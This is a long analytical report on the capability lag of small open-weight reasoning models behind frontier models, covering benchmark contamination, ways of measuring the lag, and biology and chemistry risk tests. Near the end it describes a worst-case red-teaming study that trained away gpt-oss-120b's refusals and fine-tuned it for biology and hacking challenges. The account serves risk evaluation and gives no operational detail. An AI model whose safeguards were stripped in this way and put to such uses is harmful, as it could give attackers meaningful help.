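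| Model | Released before the 2025 contests | AIME 2024, developer | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 79.2 | 81.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 72.6 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | yes | 70.0 | 55.0 | 33.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | yes | 69.7 | 49.2 | 31.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | yes | 50.0 | 33.3 | 18.3 |
| QwQ-32B | no | 79.5 | 65.8 | 47.5 |
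| gpt-oss-20b | no | 96.0 (tools) | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| o3 | no | 95.2 (tools) | 89.2 | 77.5 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B nearly matches o1 on AIME 2024, but not on newer problems. It was 7 points behind o1's December version on AIME 2024, but 22 behind on AIME 2025 and 15 behind on HMMT. Epoch AI found a 17-point gap on a mock AIME (56% for the distilled model, 73% for o1). A gap this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. *Evaluation is All You Need* also puts the distilled model at 56.6% on AIME 2025, so the 60.0% in the table was not low because of bad luck.

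DeepSeek itself made a more modest claim, that the model is comparable to o1-mini. The AIME 2024 rerun supports this claim, but Balunovic and colleagues' results can't confirm it on new problems because they include neither o1-mini nor o1-preview.

Several comparisons suggest that AIME 2024 scores were too high. Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' results to adjust for the difference in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 exams. Many models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40% better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and people alike, which may not be quite true. If the inflation is real, it makes small models seem to have caught up with the frontier sooner than they did.

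A model's score on an old contest can be inflated because it memorised the problems, or because its developers used the contest to choose between versions of the model, which favours the version that happens to suit those 30 problems. New contests can also include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems, mostly easier ones, but of only one HMMT problem.

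The retests are consistent with the claim that QwQ-32B matches R1. It scored 4 points lower than R1 on AIME 2025 and 6 points higher on HMMT, and neither difference is large enough to show that one model is better. It tied with o1 on HMMT but scored 16 points lower on AIME 2025. Balunovic and colleagues give margins of error of about 9 points either way for scores near 50%. They treat the four answers to each problem as independent, so these margins are too narrow for judging how a model would do on another year's contest.

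Across both contests, QwQ-32B trailed o1 most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. It solved 47.4% of those problems and o1 solved 61.8%, while in geometry and number theory it was within 4 points of o1. A newer version of s1-32B, trained on R1's solutions, solved 56.2% of the algebra problems but only 19.7% of those in combinatorics. Balunovic and colleagues say combinatorics typically demands more creativity, while algebra problems can more often be solved with standard techniques. A small model may have learned those techniques well but be worse at finding an unfamiliar approach.

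Among small models, gpt-oss-20b has the strongest result. It beat o1 by 8 points on AIME 2025 and by 27 on HMMT, eight months after OpenAI published the December version of o1, and it did better than the top 1% of human contestants on both. It had no tools in these tests, whereas OpenAI's own AIME figures came from runs with tools. Over four contests from 2025, it averaged 80.4%, compared with 85.3% for o3 and 86.3% for o4-mini. All four contests took place before its release, so its training data could have included some of the problems, but HMMT, where it led o1 by 27 points, shows the least sign of contamination.

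These results are all for mathematics. On LiveBench, a regularly updated set of tests that also covers programming and data analysis, Epoch AI lists 46% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 76% for o1. An Anthropic model from October 2024 scored 59%, although it solved only 8% of the mock AIME. Long reasoning had put the distilled model far ahead of the Anthropic model on contest problems, but the distilled model trailed by 13 points on this broader test.

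### Proofs and newer models

AIME and HMMT award marks only for final answers. Balunovic and colleagues also tested six models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose six problems require full proofs. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked its best by comparing them in pairs. Two human judges then marked the chosen proof without knowing which model had written it. GPT-5 did best with 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal. An updated version of R1 got 2.9 points, or 7%, although it had scored 89.2% on AIME 2025.

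The olympiad problems are much harder than AIME's, so proof writing may explain only part of that drop. The test included no small open models. Their final-answer scores are a poor guide to how they would have done, since a much larger open model got nearly full marks on AIME but proved very little on the olympiad problems.

Balunovic and colleagues' published results end in autumn 2025, so they do not cover small models released in 2026. AIME 2026 is a clean test for gpt-oss-20b and other models from 2025, but testing a model released late in 2026 requires newer problems, which also need to be harder. Balunovic and colleagues expected that final-answer contests might stop separating the best models as early as 2026. gpt-oss-20b already scores 89% on AIME 2025, so these contests will soon stop separating small models too.

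## How many months small open models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one gaming GPU trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The lag could be much shorter in contest mathematics, where QwQ-32B matched o1 on AIME 2024 three months after o1's release. Most later estimates cover the largest open models, which need a server and stay closer to the frontier. The few 2026 scores for models that fit on one GPU suggest a lag of 10 to 13 months.

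### Ways to measure a lag

The simplest method works like a stopwatch, which starts when a closed model first reaches a score and stops when an open model does. For a score *s*, the lag is

$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

where each *t* is the first date on which a model of that kind scored at least *s*. The answer depends on which date starts the clock. OpenAI published o1's first AIME score, 74.4%, on 12 September 2024. It released the model on 5 December and published the improved score of 79.2% on 17 December. QwQ-32B beat both scores on 5 March 2025, which is 174 days after the first date, 90 after the second and 78 after the third.

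Companies also have their models for some time before they release them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. The lag between public releases therefore doesn't show how far an open model trails the companies' internal models.

The average time open models take to match a frontier score also leaves out the scores they haven't matched yet. If no open model has reached a score after eight months, the lag for that score is at least eight months, but it isn't counted in the average.

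A second method fits one straight line to the best closed models' scores over time and another to the best open models' scores. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. If the closed line is *a_c* + *b_c t* and the open line is *a_o* + *b_o t*, the lag at score *s* is

$$L(s) = \frac{s-a_o}{b_o} - \frac{s-a_c}{b_c}$$

Measuring the lag between trend lines makes the result less dependent on one lucky score or release date, but it can hide a sudden change. The lag also varies with the score unless the lines are parallel. On LM Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, Epoch AI found that frontier ratings rose by 80 points a year, while ratings for models that run on one graphics card rose by 125. At those rates, the frontier would need 15 months to gain 100 points and the small models would need 9.6, so the lag would shrink by 5.4 months over those 100 points.

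Both methods need a score that stays informative for years, and most tests become too easy before then. Researchers therefore often use an index that combines many tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Epoch AI's capability index instead estimates how hard each test is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) describes the statistical model behind it, which can be written as

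$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability needed to score 50% on the test, and *k* is how sharply scores rise around that point. Fitting all the tests together puts models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. A single number can still hide large differences between subjects, such as small models doing better in mathematics than in science.

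### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch AI based its model size limit on the memory of the best gaming card of the time. The limit was 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Both limits assume the user compresses the model to about half a byte per parameter, a quarter of the usual size.

Epoch AI then calculated the average gap between trend lines on four measures. The table compares these averages with the time small models in the same data took to match o1-mini and o1, counted from each model's release. All times are in months, and the last column covers models released by mid-August 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test spanning many academic subjects.

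| Measure | Average lag | Time to match o1-mini | Time to match o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 | 4.3 | not yet (74 against 75) |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 | 4.3 | not yet (82 against 84) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 | 5.7 | not yet (1382 against 1398) |

On GPQA Diamond, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 62% in January 2025, a little over four months after o1-mini scored 60%. The best small model, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 74% in July, seven months after o1 was released with 75%. With about two more correct answers, EXAONE would have matched o1 in just over seven months, but no small model had done so by mid-August, more than eight months after o1's release.

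The four-month figure also flatters small models, because o1-mini was weak in science. Measured against o1-preview's 73.3%, they took ten months to catch up.

QwQ-32B matched o1 on AIME 2024 three months after o1's release, but it did not match o1 on the 2025 problems. In the results of Balunovic and colleagues, the small model that matched o1 on those problems was gpt-oss-20b, released eight months after o1. Testing on old problems can therefore make the lag in contest mathematics look less than half as long as testing on newer ones.

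Epoch AI found the longest lag when it compared models by users' votes, perhaps because people ask about much more than exams cover. The other three measures overlap because the Artificial Analysis index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer than its estimate.

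Long reasoning also reduces the size of the model that fits on a card. Epoch AI assumed that the card must hold about 8,000 tokens, which take 6.6 gibibytes of memory, but it notes that some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, which would take about 15 gibibytes. By the same arithmetic, the RTX 5090 would then have room for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, so QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would no longer fit without further compression or other memory savings.

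### One-card models in 2026

Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists no newer estimate for models that fit on one card. But the data behind its May 2026 estimate for open models of any size include one of about the right size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026. Epoch AI identifies it as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. It scores 144.9 on the capability index, between OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year earlier. The small model therefore trails by about 10 to 12 months.

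Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2, a level that GPT-5 had passed less than six months earlier. Fitting on one card therefore seems to add at least four months to the lag. The comparison is rough because the Qwen model's score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, and a hosted model may differ from the downloadable version.

*The LLM Time Machine* tracks the best open models that run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. In September 2024 the best was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, which scored 71% on MMLU-Pro. By April 2026 it was a model with 27 billion parameters, which scored 86%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 86% about 13 months earlier, in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's 2025 data. But the two scores come from different testers, and scores were already so close to the top that GPT-5 scored only one point higher in August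 2025. A one-point difference can therefore change the lag by months.

Neither result shows small models getting closer to the frontier since Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. If anything, they have fallen slightly further behind, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The gap may be larger in everyday use. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) disputes the claim that Qwen models with 27 or 35 billion parameters are almost as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus. Ellis runs a small software company where a graphics card for local models paid for itself within two or three months, but does not trust the models to work unsupervised. They can get stuck in endless loops or make things up, especially after compression to fit a consumer card. This is one company's experience, but it concerns the compressed versions that owners of gaming cards have to use, and test scores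 often do not cover those versions.

### The largest open models

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models of any size had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Open models sometimes caught up completely. Before o1-mini came out, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model on the index.

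In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the test scores and recalculated the index. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. This rule favors open models, and requiring the open model's actual score to be higher would lengthen the lag to six months.

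*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the stopwatch method on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

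The choice of index can matter more than the choice of model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 70 times Epoch AI's limit for one gaming card. Its lag ranges from about one and a half to six months, depending on the method:

| Measure | Method | Lag of Kimi K3, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
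| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | stopwatch | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's capability index | nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI's capability index | trend lines | 6.1 |

All the figures except Raschka's come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, whose trend lines compare Chinese and American models. It attributes much of the difference between the indexes to what they test. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is strong in programming. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed a closed model that was seven months old.

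Kimi K3.1 Pro's position also depends on the index. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, while the two models were level on Raschka's index.

These lags all measure how long ago the frontier was as good as an open model is now. The forecast time for open models to reach today's frontier can be much longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projected that Chinese models would need 11 months to catch up to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, or nearly 9 if the fastest-improving Chinese companies kept up their pace.

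Open models seem to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. In 2026, analysts used 17 tests to measure how long open models took to reach score thresholds, mostly set 5 points apart, after a closed model had reached them. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Part of the gap could also arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals.

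Open models also trail by more than the four-month average on newer tests. On Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, which requires visual and spatial reasoning, they trailed by about seven months in September 2026. In cybersecurity, they trailed by six to seven months.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use a different set of tests for each. The reasoning era began with o1, and the first open model to match it, DeepSeek's updated R1, came 8.5 months later, in May 2025. In the agent era that followed, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

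*How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows the lag on the Intelligence Index falling from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But in the count across 17 tests, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. Three eras are little evidence for a regular halving, and the falling lags come from public tests that developers can train for. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

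### Why reasoning spread quickly

A successful model shows competitors that a method works, even if its developer keeps the details secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. OpenAI revealed little about o1's training, yet DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview.

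DeepSeek then made the next step much easier by publishing R1's training method, weights and full chains of thought. Muennighoff and colleagues used R1's reasoning to train a new version of s1-32B. Epoch AI dates this version to 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, and lists its GPQA Diamond score as 63.6%, up from 59.6% for the original.

Small reasoning models also depend on strong open base models. DeepSeek, the Berkeley group, and Muennighoff and colleagues all started from models that Alibaba or Meta had already pretrained. Pretraining a small model well takes a lot of compute. QwQ-32B is much easier to run than R1, but Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, almost as many as the updated R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴.

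Better graphics cards also helped by raising Epoch AI's size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, but they cannot explain all of the progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* points out that the most expensive MacBook Pro had the same maximum memory from late 2023 to 2026, while the models it could run improved greatly.

Catch-up can also be measured by the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level. An older estimate, based on pretraining from 2012 to 2023, is about threefold a year. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 put the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how the results were averaged. A critic objected that the individual results ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, and blamed two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation. Without those two, the averages were 16-fold to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that part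 of the objection. Their forecasts for the following year were similar, at about 13-fold for the critic and 20-fold for the analyst. None of these rates includes the extra computation that long chains of thought require for every answer.

### What could slow the spread

Companies can make distillation harder by hiding their models' chains of thought, as OpenAI has done since o1-preview. This prevents others from copying a newer model's reasoning word for word, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini's. DeepSeek was still able to train R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers. R1 and later open models show their reasoning in full, so developers of small models always have a teacher model, even if it is some months behind the frontier. They can also use a closed model to judge their own model's answers, which doesn't require access to the closed model's reasoning.

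AI companies have also started to act against customers who copy their models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens. Google complained that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. Usage limits may stop copying on that scale, but small models need far fewer outputs. Even the 59,029 requests behind s1-32B could be hard to tell from ordinary use if they came from several accounts.

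Stopping distillation would probably slow open developers but not stop them from competing. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar performance with several times less computation, and saves far more on narrow skills such as contest mathematics. It doubts that this can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

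The US uses export controls to preserve that disadvantage by limiting China's access to advanced chips, but Chinese companies have been able to rent chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It is too early to measure the rule's effect on the lag. It would hardly affect a project like s1-32B, whose final training run took about 7 chip-hours, but it could delay the base models that such projects start from, since many come from Alibaba.

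Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could train their models directly on feedback from users. This may also give them an advantage that open developers cannot easily copy, because a developer whose model runs on other people's computers sees little of how they use it.

Small open models also depend on a few companies continuing to publish their weights. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta had become less committed to open ones. R1's success, however, led Baidu to start publishing weights after years of keeping its models closed. Alibaba has continued to release small models, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 that Willison ran on a laptop in November 2026. If Alibaba stopped, its existing models would remain available, but developers would have to build on increasingly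 old ones or find another company willing to pay for pretraining.

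## Biology and chemistry tests: whether better reasoning brings dangerous skill

Training a model on mathematics and code raises its scores on science exams but adds little to the specialist facts it can recall. Dangerous work in biology and chemistry depends on such facts, on hands-on skill that people seldom write down, and on experiments that can take weeks. Large open models now outscore experts on written biology tests, but developers have rarely run those tests on small models. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI help did not make novices more likely to finish their tasks.

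### What carries over from mathematics

On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's R1 scores twice as high as V3, a chat model built on the same base model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 leads by only 5 points (30.1% against 24.9%). R1's training also included some factual questions, so even that small lead may not come from its training on mathematics.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model solely on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model, and the other by reinforcement learning with GRPO. In the table, HeadQA consists of multiple-choice questions from exams for healthcare specialists, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

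| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies gained about 40 points on AIME and about 14 on GPQA Diamond, so some of the skill carries over to science. On HeadQA, which depends more on specialist knowledge, neither copy's score changed by more than 3 points.

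Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning carries over to other subjects better than imitation does. The copy of the model trained by imitation got worse at programming and at following instructions. But they used a learning rate 50 times higher for imitation, which may have caused some of the decline.

Medicine gives a clearer view of knowledge-heavy work, because many research groups have trained small models for it. *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, a 2025 paper, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size after identical medical training. The distilled model averaged 38.1% on five medical tests and the ordinary one 52.8%. When the researchers added reinforcement learning, the distilled model's average fell to 31.5% and the ordinary model's rose to 60.0%. They also had GPT-4o check the facts in each reasoning step against medical textbooks. Before the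 reinforcement learning, 56% of the distilled model's steps agreed with the textbooks, compared with 63% of the ordinary model's.

The comparison is not quite a fair test of long reasoning, because the distilled model started from a mathematics-specialised Qwen model and its weakness in medicine may come from that earlier step. In either case, a strong mathematical background did not help it learn medicine.

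Longer reasoning helps in medicine when the model already knows the relevant facts. *m1* (2025) reports that medical models with 7 and 32 billion parameters became more accurate when allowed to reason longer. On one question, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 medical examples reasoned longest but still answered incorrectly because it lacked a necessary fact. A copy trained on 23,000 examples and a larger model trained on 1,000 both answered correctly after less reasoning. On another question, budget forcing led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

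*MedFact* (2025) found much the same when it tested the newer version of s1-32B on checking Chinese medical texts for errors. On one task, the model did substantially worse than the Qwen model it started from, while a version trained on 1,000 medical examples did better. Budget forcing brought no gain and made the models report errors that were not there.

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) sorted the questions in 11 biomedical tests and found that only 32.8% needed complex reasoning. Models consistently scored lower on those than on questions that mainly needed recall. A model that reasons better could therefore improve on the reasoning questions without learning any new medicine.

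Reasoning seems to improve scores more in chemistry than in biology. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured how much reasoning changed the accuracy of 15 models in 13 subjects. Chemistry was among the three subjects with the largest gains for 12 of the models, while reasoning lowered accuracy in subjects that depend mostly on knowledge. OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o far more in chemistry than in biology. But exam chemistry involves a lot of calculation, and these results do not show that a model could help someone make a dangerous substance.

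### More reasoning by the same small model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which users can set. Comparing a model's scores across these settings shows what longer reasoning adds in different subjects while the model's knowledge stays the same. The table gives scores without tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many fields, MMLU is an easier multiple-choice test of many subjects, and HealthBench grades conversations about health.

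| Test | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | gpt-oss-20b, high effort | Gain | gpt-oss-120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1 | 91.7 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8 | 71.5 | 14.7 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 10.9 | 6.7 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 4.9 | 90.0 |
| HealthBench | 40.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 | 57.6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 9.0 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 30.0 |

Longer reasoning more than doubles gpt-oss-20b's score in mathematics but hardly changes its scores on health. The larger gpt-oss-120b leads it by less than a point on AIME 2025 and by 15 points on HealthBench. HealthBench also rewards clear communication, so the 15-point gap doesn't reflect knowledge alone. Still, gpt-oss-20b scores slightly higher than o1 on HealthBench, so a small model has caught up with an earlier frontier model in at least one field outside mathematics and code.

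The gap in factual recall is wider still. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answers 6.7% of questions correctly, gpt-oss-120b 16.8% and the closed model o4-mini 23.4%. gpt-oss-20b answers 91.4% of the questions wrongly, so it almost never declines to answer. A novice who relied on it for rare facts would have trouble telling which answers were right.

### Written biology tests on open models

OpenAI, Meta and the AI company Reflection AI all use biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Three of these tests ask the model to pick out the correct statements from a list, which in the virology test has four to ten entries. A program marks an answer as correct only if the model selects every correct statement and no incorrect one:

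$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{S}_i = S_i\right]$$

Here *S_i* is the set of correct statements for question *i*, and *Ŝ_i* is the set the model selected. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. A good score is therefore much harder to get by luck than on GPQA Diamond. The fourth test, World-Class Biology, asks for written answers, which other models grade against experts' notes.

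Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b and the company's own 501-billion-parameter Beam.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33 | 59.3 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14 | 47.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 107 | 21.1 | 56.4 |
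| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31 | 61.0 |

All 13 models that Reflection AI tested beat the expert reference on the molecular biology and human pathogen tests. These tests cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment fails, so they are closer to practical work than a general science exam, though they still measure only answers to questions. Reflection AI did not test QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's distilled models or gpt-oss-20b. With 117 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b is larger than the small models discussed here, but its compressed form fits on a single data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

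The best direct evidence on a small model comes from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The report assesses CWM, an open model with 32 billion parameters trained to write code and reason about it. Meta compared it with gpt-oss-120b and two other larger open models on tests of biological and chemical knowledge and of experimental design. These included SecureBio's tests on virology, molecular biology and human pathogens, and private tests closer to actual threats. CWM consistently scored no higher than the other models.

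CWM's skill in code therefore did not make it unusually good at biology. The comparison cannot show how much reasoning training added, because Meta did not compare CWM with an earlier version from before that training. That CWM is no better than gpt-oss-120b is also only weakly reassuring, because gpt-oss-120b beats the expert reference on two of these tests. Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not try training CWM further on harmful material.

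Chemistry has been tested much less than biology. OpenAI treats biological and chemical risk as one category, but all five tests it describes concern biology. Meta included a public multiple-choice test of chemical knowledge but focused its assessment on biological agents. This gap is significant because there is evidence that reasoning helps more in chemistry than in biology.

Some official tests do not measure biological skill. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's centre for AI standards (CAISI), covers one of the best large open models. Its biology test records whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

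### OpenAI's worst-case study

Tests of a model as released can miss what it could do after further training. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They did not repeat this with gpt-oss-20b, so any conclusion about small models has to be inferred from a larger one.

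Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They first used reinforcement learning to remove almost all of the model's refusals. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions, including ones about errors in laboratory protocols.

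The resulting model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, though it beat o3 by one point on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's updated R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

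How the models compare with experts depends on the type of question. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20% on long written questions about biological threats. But on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI also tested the models on questions scientists wrote about protocols from their own laboratory work that are not available online, and no model reached 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score for experts.

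Majority voting, which greatly improved the AIME scores of DeepSeek's small models, did not improve scores on the questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. This fits the evidence from medicine, since voting cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

One result complicates the view that knowledge is the main limit. OpenAI had cut some of gpt-oss's biological training data by about half, but not o4-mini's. After both models were given the same training to remove refusals, they scored about equally well on biology tests. The cut may have removed mostly repeated facts, or these tests may depend less on memorised facts than they seem to.

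The comparison with other open models probably understates what those models could do, because Wallace and colleagues did not give them the extra training that gpt-oss received or the same tools. Even without that help, another open model usually came close to gpt-oss. In the 2026 conference version, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release of gpt-oss by itself caused limited net new harm. They also warned that a series of releases could each add little but together reach a dangerous level, and that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

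Extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player exploits a weakness in a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional challenges held out of training, the model improved only slightly and stayed 3 points below o3. In five simulated networks that required a chain of steps, no model succeeded unaided. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. The model did not try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%.

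Trying again many times would help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. If the attempts were independent, *α* would be 1. A lower value means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each new one adds less. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but they would be likely to attract attention on a live system.

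### Whether search can supply the missing facts

A small model with web search can look up facts it does not remember. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 10.9% to 17.3% and narrowed its gap with gpt-oss-120b from 4.0 points to 1.7. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of their biology gains to the browser and the removal of refusals. A small model's size may therefore limit it less in practice than a low SimpleQA score suggests.

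Search can only find what someone has written down. In OpenAI's study, all the models did worse than the median expert on protocol errors, including those that could browse. A person can also search the web without a model, so the relevant question is how much the model adds to an ordinary search, which scores on written tests do not measure.

Further training can also add knowledge. After medical training, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* scored 71.6% on a test based on US medical licensing questions, so small models can evidently learn a good deal of a specialist field. But medicine has large public collections of questions with known answers. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Reinforcement learning also needs a quick way to check answers, and a laboratory experiment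 is far slower than a program that marks an AIME answer.

### From written answers to laboratory work

The strongest objection to written tests is that laboratory work needs skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory. Access to language models did not raise the share of tasks that novices completed within the study, though exploratory analyses suggest that it helped them get started and get further through the protocols. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells or keeping samples sterile is easier to learn by watching.

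Other studies of novices involve no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 people to answer written questions and do computer-based tasks, including SecureBio's virology and human pathogen tests. Such studies can show whether a model helps people find answers, but not whether those people could do the laboratory work.

Reflection AI ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, with only Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3 to help. An expert scored the plans, but nobody carried them out. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's combined score.

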